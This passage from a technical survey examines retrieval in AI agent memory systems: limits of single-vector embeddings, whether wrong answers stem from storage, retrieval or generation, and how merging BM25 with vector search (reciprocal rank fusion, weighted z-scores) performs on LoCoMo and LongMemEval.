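These are minimums, and the real requirement is higher. To estimate it for pairs, Weller and colleagues optimised the question and text vectors directly, without using any language. With 12 dimensions they could retrieve every pair among 47 texts, and with 45 dimensions every pair among 626. A curve through these points suggests limits of about 4 million texts for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096, though these sizes are far beyond any they tested.

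### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues then built a plain-language test called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 texts lists fewer than 50 things that an invented person likes. Each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes a particular thing, and the correct answer is always two people. These pairs are all drawn from the same 46 people and include nearly every possible pair among them. A small version of the test contains only the texts about those 46 people.

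The scores below are percentages at each model's full size. All the models use one vector per text except BM25, which matches keywords, and GTE-ModernColBERT, which keeps a vector for every token and adds up the best match score for each question token.

| Method | Recall@2, 46 texts | Recall@10, 46 texts | Recall@10, 50,000 texts | Recall@100, 50,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 90.4 | 93.6 |
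| GTE-ModernColBERT | 83.5 | 97.6 | 34.6 | 54.8 |
| Promptriever | 54.3 | 90.0 | 6.8 | 18.9 |
| GritLM | 38.4 | 75.4 | 4.1 | 12.9 |
| Gemini Embedding | 33.7 | 72.4 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| E5-Mistral | 29.5 | 68.1 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 19.4 | 54.9 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 19.0 | 52.3 | 1.8 | 4.8 |

The two middle columns use the same questions and correct answers, so the difference between them comes from the added distractors. The distractors reduce Promptriever's Recall@10 from 90.0 to 6.8, but BM25's only from 100.0 to 90.4.

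The test suits BM25 very well because the question and the right texts use the same word for the thing somebody likes. Weller and colleagues also checked BM25's failures when removing overlapping items from the list. When they replaced the items in the small version's texts with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, to below those of most of the embedding models. Qwen3 Embedding's score fell by 38.9%.

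### Does the limit explain the scores?

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't explain why the models do so badly on LIMIT. Weller and colleagues found in an experiment that 12 dimensions are enough for all pairs among 46 texts, and every model in the table has at least 1,024. They conclude that the models must have other weaknesses. Training on similar questions hardly helped, and Recall@10 on the full test never rose above 2.8.

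S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, note that 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough to return any set of *k* texts, so five are enough to return any pair in LIMIT. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, found that the number of dimensions needed grows with *k*, not with the number of texts stored. Both results allow the right texts to score only slightly higher than the others, so rounding or a small change in wording could reverse the ranking.

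Requiring a gap adds a limit that more dimensions don't remove. Wang and colleagues show that in a large store, not every set of *k* texts can have a gap larger than about 1 ÷ √*k*. By that formula, the gap of 0.2 that Weller and colleagues assume is impossible to achieve for every set once sets have more than about 25 texts.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trace the models' errors to how they place the question, in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. They kept the text vectors unchanged and computed, for each question, the vector that would best pick out its right texts. On nearly all of 20 test sets, including LIMIT, these ideal question vectors reached a recall above 95%, even with a small, old embedding model of 768 dimensions. The models' own question vectors rarely reached 50% and often stayed under 25%. On LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B learned its training questions perfectly but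 found only 6.8% of the right texts for new ones, although it had seen all of those texts in training. The ideal vectors are a generous standard because they are computed from the right answers. Wikum and colleagues also grant that a better training method might close some of the gap.

In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) constructed questions and texts for which a single vector per text would need exponentially many dimensions to rank every right text first, while several vectors per text would need only a modest number of dimensions. They turned this construction into a test called ANDOR, on which single-vector models did poorly. Training improved those models only slightly, but it greatly improved models that use several vectors per text.

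The number of dimensions probably doesn't limit vector search over one person's history. The extrapolated curve puts the limit for pairs with 1,024 dimensions at 4 million messages, which would take 110 years to write at 100 messages a day. Most questions also need only a few items, about two sessions on average in LongMemEval-S. Questions that gather many scattered remarks, such as every restaurant the user visited in a year, need larger sets and come closer to the theorem's limit.

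In a VentureBeat article, one of the LIMIT researchers says that a search that keeps returning one of the relevant texts instead of all of them is a warning sign. An agent that finds T3 but not T4 shows this sign, but in a small store the likelier cause is messages like T6 crowding it out. LIMIT's results are also relevant to conversations because each of its texts has dozens of facts stored in one vector and each question asks about one of them, much like a long session that mentions an allergy once.

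### Do the best embedding models also search memories best?

Developers often choose an embedding model by its score on MTEB, a large public collection of tests that includes search over passages such as encyclopedia articles and web pages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined in *LMEB* whether that score also predicts how well a model searches memories. Their test combines 22 datasets in four groups. The dialogue group contains LoCoMo, LongMemEval, REALTALK and three others. The other three groups cover past events, general facts in documents, and know-how such as tool descriptions and records of earlier tasks. They ran 30 embedding models without extra training and scored them by nDCG@10, a measure out of 100 that rewards placing the evidence near the top of the first ten results.

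The two sets of scores were only weakly related. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the two scores rise together in a straight line:

| Part of LMEB | Correlation with MTEB retrieval scores |
|---|---|
| All 22 datasets | 0.267 |
| Dialogue | 0.092 |
| Past events | 0.064 |
| Facts in documents | 0.187 |
| Know-how | 0.537 |

Only the last of these correlations differs significantly from zero. For dialogue, 30 models are too few for a precise estimate, and the data are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4. Even so, an MTEB ranking is a poor guide to which model will find things in a conversation.

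Model size is also a poor guide to dialogue scores. In the Qwen3-Embedding family, the model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 50.97 on dialogue, the one with 4 billion scored 43.58, and the one with 8 billion scored 51.69. stella_en_400M_v5, a model from another family with 0.435 billion parameters, scored higher than all three, at 55.84. The best dialogue score of any model was 59.60.

Dialogue was the weakest of the four groups for 24 of the 30 models. Scores on different datasets aren't strictly comparable, and one of the dialogue sets has an average of 36 right items per question, which makes it harder to score well in the first ten results. But another experiment by Zhao and colleagues points to a real ranking problem. They had rerankers, which read the question and each result together, reorder the first 100 results from one embedding model. The best reranker raised the dialogue score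 from 50.80 to 66.42. So for many questions, the embedding model had found the right message but ranked it below others that were merely similar.

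## Do wrong answers come mostly from retrieval or from generation?

A wrong answer can come from retrieval, when the right message ranks too low and the model has to answer without it, or from generation, when the model has the message in its context window and still gets the answer wrong. In most 2026 studies that sorted wrong answers by cause, retrieval failures outnumbered generation failures when the search was weak or the evidence was scattered across a conversation. When the search found nearly everything, most of the remaining errors came from generation.

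The answer to Q2, "What was wrong with my vehicle?", depends on T3 and T4. A system that keeps only extracted notes may have shortened those messages to "the user took the car to the garage" and lost the mechanic's diagnosis, which is a storage failure. If the store still holds T4 but the search returns only T3 and T6, that is a retrieval failure. If the model receives both T3 and T4 but answers that the car needs a new clutch, that is a generation failure.

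Many real errors are harder to attribute to either retrieval or generation. The search may return T3 without T4, or it may rank T4 ninth of ten and the model may overlook it. Studies use different rules to classify such cases, which explains a good part of their disagreement.

### Nine combinations of storage and search

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, combined three ways of storing a conversation with three ways of searching it. The first storage method kept the raw text in pieces of three turns. The second, modelled on the memory system Mem0, used a language model to extract separate facts from each session and update older facts that conflicted with new ones. The third used a model to write one summary per session. The search methods were BM25, vector search, and a hybrid in which GPT-5.2 reranked the top ten results from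 each of the other two.

They ran all nine combinations on the 1,540 LoCoMo questions that have answers. GPT-5-mini wrote each answer from the top five retrieved items. A judge model then sorted the wrong answers into retrieval failures, failures to use a relevant item (which this report calls generation failures), and the few answers that contradicted the retrieved text. The figures below are percentages of all questions.

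| Stored as | Search | Correct | Retrieval failure | Use failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | BM25 | 59.2 | 35.3 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| Raw text | Vector | 77.9 | 15.8 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Raw text | Hybrid | 81.1 | 11.4 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Extracted facts | BM25 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 3.9 | 11.9 |
| Extracted facts | Vector | 72.2 | 21.2 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Extracted facts | Hybrid | 77.3 | 15.1 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
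| Summaries | BM25 | 62.7 | 29.8 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Summaries | Vector | 70.1 | 20.4 | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| Summaries | Hybrid | 73.3 | 18.2 | 7.1 | 2.6 |

Averaged over the three storage methods, accuracy was 57.1% with BM25, 73.4% with vector search and 77.2% with the hybrid. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the search method matters far more than the storage method, which they say changes accuracy by only 3 to 8 points. Their accuracy figures support a weaker claim. The storage method changed accuracy by 7.8 points under vector and hybrid search but by 13.3 points under BM25, and most of the 20-point gap between search methods comes from BM25's poor results. A developer running vector search over summaries would have gained 7.8 points by storing the raw text instead, which takes no model calls, or 3.2 points by switching to the hybrid.

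Retrieval failures ran from 11.4% to 46.3% of questions and use failures from about 4% to 8%, so retrieval was the larger cause in every row. However, the retrieval category can include facts that the system never stored, because the judge saw the question, the reference answer, the system's answer and the retrieved items, but not the store. With the same search, the rate of "retrieval" failures was 4 to 11 percentage points higher for extracted facts than for raw text, probably in part because the extraction dropped some facts.

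The rows for raw text avoid this problem, because a store of raw text loses nothing. In those rows, the ratio of retrieval failures to use failures falls from about 7 to 1 under BM25 to under 2 to 1 under hybrid search. Better search lowered the ratio by removing retrieval failures, and a better search method than this hybrid would presumably lower it further. The model didn't get much worse at using the evidence, which it failed to do on 6% to 10% of questions in all nine combinations, excluding retrieval failures.

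The judge's labels are uncertain in both directions. Its instructions count an error as a use failure if at least one retrieved item was relevant, so if a search found T3 but not T4, the judge could blame the model for the missing diagnosis. But the judge also missed many use failures. Human annotators labelled 200 of the wrong answers and found 154 retrieval failures and 39 use failures, while the judge counted 163 and 31. It recognised only 23 of the 39 use failures the annotators found.

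Yuan and colleagues tested one answering model on one test set and always retrieved five results. They report a correlation of 0.98 between accuracy and the share of retrieved items that were relevant, but they calculated it from only nine points, three of them from the weak BM25 runs.

### Checking each stage separately

*EvalMem* (2026) runs three separate checks on every question instead of asking a judge to pick one cause. The first looks for the needed fact in the system's memory store. The second looks for it in the ten results that the system's own search returned. In the third, the answering model gets exactly the right evidence and answers the question again.

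The first check can miss facts that are in the store, because it is itself a search. When *EvalMem* ran one vector search with the question as the query, it missed 29.8% of the evidence in the store. A check that worked this way would have wrongly counted many stored facts as missing from the store. The final version searches up to four times, using both keywords and embeddings, and adds the known evidence to the query. It missed 4.4% of the evidence.

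If the fact isn't in the store, *EvalMem* doesn't also count the error as a retrieval failure. It labels only wrong answers, and the percentages are again shares of all questions. The table gives averages for seven memory systems, with the small model GPT-4o-mini writing the answers.

| Test | Correct | Retrieval | Storage | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 68.1 | 22.1 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| LongMemEval-S | 73.4 | 18.3 | 8.5 | 5.4 |
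| DynaMem-Bench | 60.8 | 25.9 | 9.7 | 5.0 |

In *EvalMem*'s own test, DynaMem-Bench, each memory system holds a separate conversation with a simulated user whose circumstances change and sometimes change back. The simulated user must mention certain facts in every session, so all the systems are given the same facts even though their conversations differ. Retrieval defects were more common in this test than on LoCoMo, partly because searches returned outdated messages.

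Retrieval is the largest category in all three tests, and it remained so with each of the three answering models that *EvalMem* tried. The size of its lead depends on the definition. One wrong answer can carry several labels, so on LoCoMo the three categories add up to 36.3% of questions although only 31.9% of the answers were wrong. The 22.1% for retrieval also includes four different problems:

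| Retrieval problem on LoCoMo | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The search missed a stored fact | 12.0 |
| The evidence came sixth or lower in the results | 3.8 |
| Evidence made up less than 20% of the retrieved text | 4.4 |
| The question had no answer, but the search returned something misleading | 2.0 |

In the second and third rows, the evidence reached the model. *EvalMem* assigns these errors to retrieval because a good search puts the evidence first and returns little else. It is just as reasonable to expect a good model to find the right message among ten short ones. If these errors counted as generation failures instead, generation failures would affect up to 14.7% of questions and retrieval failures about 14%.

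The 22.1% also depends on the cut-offs. If the limit for the share of useful text were 10% instead of 20%, the third row would fall from 4.4 to 1.8, and at 30% it would rise to 8.1. *EvalMem* uses 20% because that limit agreed best with human annotators.

Another limit is that all seven systems had to use the same small embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. *EvalMem* repeated the LoCoMo test with the embedding model each system's developers had chosen. One system already used the small model. Accuracy in the other six rose or fell by 1.2 to 6.8 points, and retrieval remained the largest error category for all seven. So the shared embedding model probably affects how large the retrieval share is, but not which category is largest.

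Moving from GPT-4o-mini to the stronger GPT-4.1 reduced retrieval and generation defects on LoCoMo by 1.9 points each, which was 29% of the generation defects but only 9% of the retrieval defects. Both models are old, and current ones would probably make even fewer generation errors. On this evidence, a better answering model is unlikely to make up for poor search.

The most direct way to test the diagnosis is to repair the search and see whether answers improve. *EvalMem* added MemWiki, an index that a program builds from a system's stored memories. The index holds single facts, topic tags, questions that a memory could answer, and summaries across sessions, all linked to the original entries. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on LoCoMo and 2.3 on LongMemEval-S, while retrieval defects fell by 3.2 points on both. Most of the removed defects therefore became correct answers, which supports the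 idea that retrieval defects had caused the errors. But the repair removed only about a seventh of the retrieval defects on LoCoMo, and it doesn't show that the rest could be removed or that removing them would help as much.

### Facts lost before any search

Some other studies find larger losses at storage than *EvalMem* does. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces five small test sets meant to make memory systems fail in particular ways. For each needed memory, a judge model checks in order whether the store has any trace of it, whether the stored version kept the critical details, whether the search returned it, and whether the answering model used it. The first failed check determines the error's label.

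In one example, a man called Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The memory system recorded that he builds automatons and keeps a motivation chart, but not the threshold. Asked whether he would start one at 5 out of 10, the model answered "probably not" but allowed for a small related task. A better search couldn't have improved that answer, because the threshold wasn't in the store.

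Garg and colleagues tested four memory systems and found that nearly all failures came from lost details or from the search, except in Mem0, which often failed to store long texts in full. Errors in using retrieved memories were rare. People checked a sample of 364 of the judge's labels and found 106 failed searches, 108 storage losses (56 facts missing from the store and 52 that had lost details), and no failures by the answering model. The shares of each failure type don't show how often they happen in ordinary use, since the tests were built to provoke them. The absence of generation failures is also partly due to the questions, which mostly ask the model to apply one short rule or list a few preferences.

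Even in these short tests, it can be hard to tell retrieval errors from generation errors. Another character, Marek, gives a carved coin only to people he has been friends with for at least seven years. When asked whether someone who has known him for eight years will get one, the model answered "probably", and the judge called this a reasoning failure. But the memory system's note said that Marek is "usually ready" to give the coin after seven years, so "probably" was a fair reading of the note.

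A system can avoid storage errors by storing the conversation word for word. Garg and colleagues tested such a system. It did well on questions about precise conditions but poorly when the answer required several messages, because a search over raw messages has to find each one separately. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, raw text worked best with vector and hybrid search, but summaries beat it with BM25.

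Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report a larger share of storage failures. They mainly study which internal parts of a model handle memory, but they also needed to know where each error began. They ran Mem0 with Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, on the 500 LongMemEval questions and collected 193 failures:

| Where the error began | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
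| Writing: the model never extracted the fact | 76 | 39% |
| Managing: the model later changed or overwrote the fact | 38 | 20% |
| Reading: the fact was in the store, but the answer was wrong | 79 | 41% |

So 59% of the failures began before any search. In *EvalMem*, storage caused less than half as many failures as retrieval on LongMemEval-S. Differences between the two studies probably explain most of this disagreement. Mem0 keeps only the facts that a model extracts, and an 8B model is a weak extractor. *EvalMem* tested other systems with a stronger model. The studies also define the last stage differently. "Reading" in Mao and colleagues combines failed searches with failures by the answering model, so we can't tell from their figures which is larger.

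Mao and colleagues counted an answer as a failure if it shared too few words with the reference answer, so their failures probably include some correct answers worded differently. They also attribute 51% of failures to the most common stage, which doesn't match the counts in the table. Sorting failures by stage automatically is unreliable. A model that read the full record of each failure named the right stage in 73.1% of cases, and Mao and colleagues' method, based on the model's internal activity, did so in 76.2%.

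*EdgeMem* (2026) traced 27 failures of other memory systems from the original conversation to the final answer. In one, a system called CAM dropped the key fact while summarising, so no search could have found it. In another, A-Mem had stored everything correctly, but its search returned only one of the three items needed. Software faults can also cause wrong answers. The paper found that the released code for MemGAS never passes the retrieved evidence to the model that writes the answer, which may explain why MemGAS had higher recall than Nano-Memory on LongMemEval-S but gave worse answers.

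### When the search is good

The share of errors that come from retrieval varies widely between studies. *Chain-of-Memory* (2026) classified 118 wrong answers on LongMemEval, and three quarters were reasoning errors. *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026) trained a system to look for evidence that earlier searches had missed, then classified the remaining errors. *LazyMem* (2026) had three people trace each error to the first stage that failed, and *ETAMem* (2026) compared wrong answers with the evidence its search had returned. The table compares their figures with those for the best combination from Yuan and colleagues. Some rows don't add up to 100% because some studies have further categories.

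| Study | Test | Errors sorted | Evidence missing | Evidence present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, raw text with hybrid search | LoCoMo | about 290 | 61% | 33% |
| *ETAMem* | LoCoMo | not given | 60% | 40% |
| *LazyMem*, 4B model | LoCoMo | 60 | 40% | 40% |
| *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* | LoCoMo | 655 | 27% | 64% |
| *Chain-of-Memory* | LongMemEval | 118 | 25% | 75% |
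| *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* | LongMemEval-S | 31 | 3% | 87% |

Part of the difference between the two test sets comes from how much evidence a question needs. *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* counts three to four evidence turns per question on LoCoMo and about 1.5 on LongMemEval-S, so a complete set is easier to find on LongMemEval-S. *LazyMem* starts with 50 results, which included all the evidence for 98% of questions on LongMemEval and 89% on LoCoMo. None of the LongMemEval errors it sorted was a retrieval miss.

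The generation errors that remain on LongMemEval often involve counting or combining facts from several sessions. With *ETAMem*, 17.3% of the multi-session questions were answered wrong even though the search had found all the evidence, and only 3.8% were answered wrong after the search had found just part of it. In *LazyMem*, a small model condensed the retrieved messages before answering, and it sometimes kept the right messages but cut a detail that mattered later. Human annotators put these errors in a separate category, which made up the other 20% of *LazyMem*'s LoCoMo errors.

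Most of a system's errors can come from generation even when it answers well. The 87% in the last row is 27 answers. If better search removes most retrieval failures, the remaining errors are mostly generation errors, even if the model makes no more of them than before.

Retrieval is again the larger problem in tests where the evidence is harder to search for. *GroupMemBench* (2026) asks questions about conversations among several people, and found that retrieval failed on 41–79% of questions, depending on the system, while reasoning failed on 7–24%. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) tests whether an agent can fill in a tool's settings from things the user said earlier, without an explicit question to search with. With stronger memory systems, there were more errors in which the agent had the evidence and ignored it, but failing to find the evidence was still the most common error.

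In tests of judgement, by contrast, wrong answers come mostly from generation. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) checks, among other things, whether a model chooses the valid memory when several conflict. For three memory systems, 61–62% of errors occurred after the search had returned the relevant memory.

When a model answers wrongly without supporting evidence, the missing evidence may not be the cause. In a sample of wrong answers from several systems, *MemForest* (2026) found 267 where the model lacked supporting evidence and 186 where the model had it. In three of the systems, the same check also found evidence missing for 29–37% of correct answers. Either the check overlooked evidence or the models often answered correctly without it, so some of the 267 errors probably had another cause.

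Supplying the missing evidence is a better test. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) compared an existing memory system, NEMORI, with one that assembles a fuller set of evidence for each question, using the same answering model for both. The fuller sets raised accuracy by 2.1 points on questions where NEMORI had retrieved all the evidence, 22.0 points where it had retrieved part of it, and 47.5 points where it had retrieved none. The last two groups made up only 31.2% of the questions but accounted for 89.1% of the improvement. NEMORI probably got more of those questions wrong initially, which left more room to improve, but the gains are large enough that retrieval still matters.

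### Why a missed message is hard to recover

If the search for Q2 doesn't return T4, no model can work out from T3 that the brakes were worn. The model can only guess or say that it doesn't know. In a generation failure, the model already has the evidence, so a better model or a second attempt may use it correctly.

Incomplete search results are most harmful when they look complete. *MemTrace* (2026), which traces errors through memory systems, describes a user whose recorded count of bird species had gone up from 27 to 32. The store held both totals, but the search returned only the old one. In another case, the question was how many items of clothing the user had to pick up or return. The search found the blazer at the dry cleaner's but not the two memories about a pair of boots, so the system counted one item. Neither result gave the model any sign that something was missing.

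Later steps can't restore what the first search left out. A reranker, for example, only reorders the results it receives. Some systems also discard messages before the model reads them. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko traced the evidence in REALTALK through each step and found that this one often discarded messages that belonged together. Selecting messages as a set instead of one at a time saved only a few and took a lot of computation. Even after a successful search, the evidence can fail to reach the model, for example when the harness saves the results to a file and the model reads only part of it.

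Returning more results helps only up to a point. In *EvalMem*, the seven systems missed fewer facts as the number of results grew, but accuracy peaked at eight to ten results and fell by 2.2 points on average between ten and twenty. Over the same range, the share of errors in which the evidence was present but buried in other text more than doubled. However, Garg and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini made hardly more reasoning errors with twenty memories than with five, except on questions about people the user had never mentioned. For those questions, the extra results described other people, and the model sometimes answered from them.

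An agent that can search again may still find the missing message if it notices the gap. If the search for Q2 returned only T3, the agent would notice, because a grinding noise at the garage suggests that a diagnosis followed. But it would have had no reason to look for a second count of birds.

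## With one query each, which method finds more, and does combining them help?

When keyword and vector search each get one query for the same question, which one finds the evidence more often depends on the dataset. BM25, a keyword method, leads by a wide margin on company records, vector search leads in some tests on LoCoMo, and the two are close on LongMemEval. Merging their results worked best on LoCoMo but added almost nothing where BM25 already found nearly all the evidence.

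Merging the results takes some care because the two methods score on different scales. For Q1, "What was the number of the Hendricks invoice?", BM25 gave T1 a score of 3.56, while the invented vector score was 0.74. If a program added these numbers, BM25 would determine the ranking for almost every question. Most systems either merge by rank alone or put both sets of scores on a common scale first.

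### Merging by rank

Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, introduced the usual way to merge by rank. Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) gives each text a score that depends only on its position in each list:

RRF score = sum over the lists of [ 1 ÷ (k + rank in that list) ]

The constant k is usually 60 and is unrelated to the *k* in Recall@k. A text that is missing from a list gets no score from that list.

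For Q3, "Which invoice have I not settled yet?", BM25 with length correction ranks T2 first, T1 second and the right answer, T5, third. It doesn't return T4, which shares no words with the question. Suppose an embedding model ranks T5 first, then T4, T1 and T2. T4 could plausibly come second, because brakes that still need replacing are a little like a bill that still needs paying.

| Turn | Keyword rank | Vector rank | Sum | RRF score |
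|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (plumber's invoice, unpaid) | 3 | 1 | 1/63 + 1/61 | 0.03227 |
| T2 (sent Henriksen) | 1 | 4 | 1/61 + 1/64 | 0.03202 |
| T1 (paid Hendricks) | 2 | 3 | 1/62 + 1/63 | 0.03200 |
| T4 (car brakes) | none | 2 | 1/62 | 0.01613 |

T5 wins and leads T2 by less than 1%, though BM25 ranked it last of the three invoices. If the vector search had ranked T4 fourth instead of second, as in the scores invented earlier for Q3, T2 would have moved up to third in that list and tied with T5.

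The margins are small because k is large. With k = 0, first place would score 1 and second place 0.5. With k = 60, they score 0.0164 and 0.0161, so appearing in both lists matters much more than coming first in one. For example, a turn that both methods rank 61st scores slightly more than a turn that one method ranks first and the other misses. This limits the damage when one method ranks an irrelevant turn first, but it also lowers the ranking of evidence that only one method can find.

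Cormack and colleagues chose k = 60 after merging 30 rankings from different configurations of one search engine, though the value made little difference. On a measure that rewards placing all the relevant documents near the top, the merged ranking scored 0.2072 at k = 0, 0.2145 at 60 and 0.2098 at 500, while the best single configuration scored 0.2016. They then merged the rankings that research groups had submitted to TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems. RRF beat the best single submission in three of four cases, and the one it didn't beat had been produced with human help. These experiments give weaker support for merging just two lists, where there aren't several other rankings to offset a poor one.

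### Merging by score

The other approach keeps the scores but rescales them. For each method, the program subtracts the average score of the candidates and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The result is called a z-score. The program then takes a weighted sum:

combined score = α × z(BM25 score) + (1 − α) × z(vector score)

The weight α lies between 0 (only vector search counts) and 1 (only BM25 counts).

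For Q3, BM25 scored T2 at 0.82, T1 at 0.76, T5 at 0.53 and the rest at zero. The invented vector scores for the same three were 0.55, 0.58 and 0.61. With α = 0.4, the combined scores are 1.05 for T1, 1.04 for T2 and 0.87 for T5, so T5, the right answer, comes third. It would come first only if BM25's weight were below about one sixth. RRF did better here because it uses only T5's third-place rank in BM25, while the weighted sum also counts how far T5's score was behind the others.

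That extra information helps with Q1. BM25 scored T1 at 3.56 and T2 at 2.04, a clear lead that came from the name Hendricks. If the embedding model confused the two names and put T2 ahead by 0.03, RRF would give T1 and T2 the same score, since each would have one first place and one second place. The weighted sum would still rank T1 first, by 1.46 to 1.08.

Developers need sample questions with known evidence to choose a good α for a weighted sum, but RRF works without them. Cormack and colleagues also argued that the scores of different search methods are arbitrary. In six of seven comparisons, RRF beat CombMNZ, an older method that adds raw scores. That result doesn't apply directly to z-scores, which remove the difference in scale.

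### Six embedding models on LoCoMo

*Training-Free Lexical-Dense Fusion for Conversational-Memory Retrieval*, by Christian Lysenstøen, has the most detailed test of merging on conversations. The test uses 1,978 LoCoMo questions, including the adversarial ones, and ranks whole sessions. BM25 scores each session's text, while vector search scores a session by its best turn, a method introduced by Nano-Memory. Lysenstøen tuned the merging weight α for each conversation on the other nine.

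BM25 alone ranked a session containing the evidence first for 64.0% of the questions. The table shows the same measure, Hit@1, for each embedding model.

| Embedding model | Vector search alone | With BM25 | Gain over vector alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| gte-base | 51.9 | 69.1 | 17.2 |
| bge-base | 54.7 | 69.9 | 15.2 |
| mxbai-large | 57.8 | 71.3 | 13.5 |
| e5-base-v2 | 58.0 | 70.2 | 12.1 |
| bge-large | 60.2 | 72.1 | 11.9 |
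| e5-large-v2 | 66.4 | 75.2 | 8.8 |

Only one of the six models, e5-large-v2, beat BM25 by itself. According to one of the paper's figure captions, all six did, but this contradicts the paper's own numbers. Combining any of the six with BM25 did beat BM25 alone, by 5.1 to 11.2 points. The weakest models improved the most when combined with BM25, and the strongest model produced the best combination.

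Combining the two methods helps an agent that reads five sessions less than the Hit@1 figures suggest. With e5-large-v2, Recall@5 was 83.3% for BM25, 86.3% for vector search and 89.4% for the two together. So merging does more to improve the order of the results than to add sessions that both methods had missed.

The weight needed little tuning, since Hit@1 with e5-large-v2 was highest at α = 0.4 and stayed above 73% for any weight from 0.25 to 0.5. The quality of the vector search mattered more. When Lysenstøen replaced best-turn scoring with the average of a session's turn vectors, which makes single facts harder to match, the combination reached only 66.6%, 2.6 points above BM25.

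Merging also gave some protection against a poorly suited scoring formula. One formula in the study, which scored sessions by a smoothed version of the maximum, cut Hit@1 to about 13% for three of the six embedding models. Adding BM25 raised these models to between 65% and 67%, roughly what BM25 achieves alone.

These results come from ten conversations. Lysenstøen estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing ten conversations at random from the ten, with repeats, and recalculating. The best combination's gain over BM25 ranged from 9.4 to 13.1 points. Drawing whole conversations is sensible because questions about the same conversation aren't independent, but it can't show how different other conversations might be, and all ten were produced the same way. Lysenstøen measured only the search, so the gain in correct answers is unknown.

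### Which questions does each method find?

The scores by question type come from the same experiment with e5-large-v2, again as Hit@1:

| Question type | Questions | BM25 | Vector | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 281 | 43.4 | 55.2 | 60.9 |
| Temporal | 321 | 58.3 | 70.4 | 74.5 |
| Single-hop | 841 | 71.2 | 71.6 | 81.0 |
| Open-domain | 89 | 37.1 | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| Adversarial | 446 | 72.6 | 64.6 | 79.6 |

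Vector search leads by about 12 points on multi-hop and temporal questions. These questions often describe events in different words than the speakers used, so BM25 has fewer words to match. On single-hop questions, the two methods score almost the same. Combining them beats either method alone on every question type except open-domain, where the combination scores one point below vector search, a difference of one question out of 89.

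BM25's lead on adversarial questions, which have no answer in the conversation, is harder to interpret. These questions tend to repeat the wording of the session they distort, which is presumably the one marked as evidence, and this suits BM25. But the model should decline to answer, and finding that session could either help it notice that the question names the wrong person or lead it to give the other person's answer.

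Merging the two methods puts the right session first for 75.2% of all questions, against 66.4% for vector search alone. Choosing one method by question type would help much less. If a program always knew the type and picked the better method for it, such as vector search for multi-hop and temporal questions and BM25 for adversarial ones, the right session would come first for 68.2%. Most of the benefit of merging therefore comes from differences between questions of the same type. On single-hop questions, for instance, the two methods have nearly equal scores but must often succeed on different questions, since merging them gains more than nine points.

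### Little to gain on LongMemEval

Lysenstøen repeated the experiment on 150 questions from LongMemEval-S, and merging barely helped:

| Method | Recall@1 | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 58.9 | 94.8 |
| Vector search, best turn | 56.8 | 95.3 |
| RRF | 59.4 | 95.6 |
| Weighted scores | 59.4 | 95.9 |

The weighted combination put the right session first for one more question in 150 than BM25 did, a gain of 0.67 percentage points. The uncertainty range ran from 2.67 points worse to 4.00 points better, so the gain wasn't statistically significant, but a real gain of three points would have been easy to miss. Recall@5 could barely improve because BM25 had already found almost all the evidence in its first five sessions. Lysenstøen attributes BM25's strength to the many words that LongMemEval's questions share with their evidence.

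The embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was also very small, with 22 million parameters against 335 million for the largest models in the LoCoMo experiment. Larger models were too slow on Lysenstøen's hardware for histories this long. A better model might add more to BM25, but a Recall@5 of 94.8% leaves little room for improvement.

*Knowledge Access Beats Model Size* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that adding BM25 to vector search raised the word-overlap score (F1) of answers from 36.5 to 44.2 across all 500 LongMemEval questions. The gain came mostly from questions about updated facts and about single things the user had said. It is a gain over vector search alone, whereas Lysenstøen's 0.67 points is a gain over BM25 alone. Both results fit the explanation that BM25 contributes more than vector search to a combination on LongMemEval. The sizes of the two gains aren't comparable, because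 Liu and colleagues scored answers instead of sessions and stored much smaller items, each a user message with its reply.

### Where BM25 leads

In MemoryAgentBench (Yuanzhe Hu, Yu Wang and Julian McAuley, 2025), an agent receives a long text piece by piece, as if it were accumulating a history, and then answers questions about it. Li and colleagues, who built REFIND, report results on this benchmark for systems that search once, using the question as the query. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers.

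| Part of the test | Questions | BM25 | text-embedding-3-small | text-embedding-3-large | Qwen3-Embedding-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts in documents | 100 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
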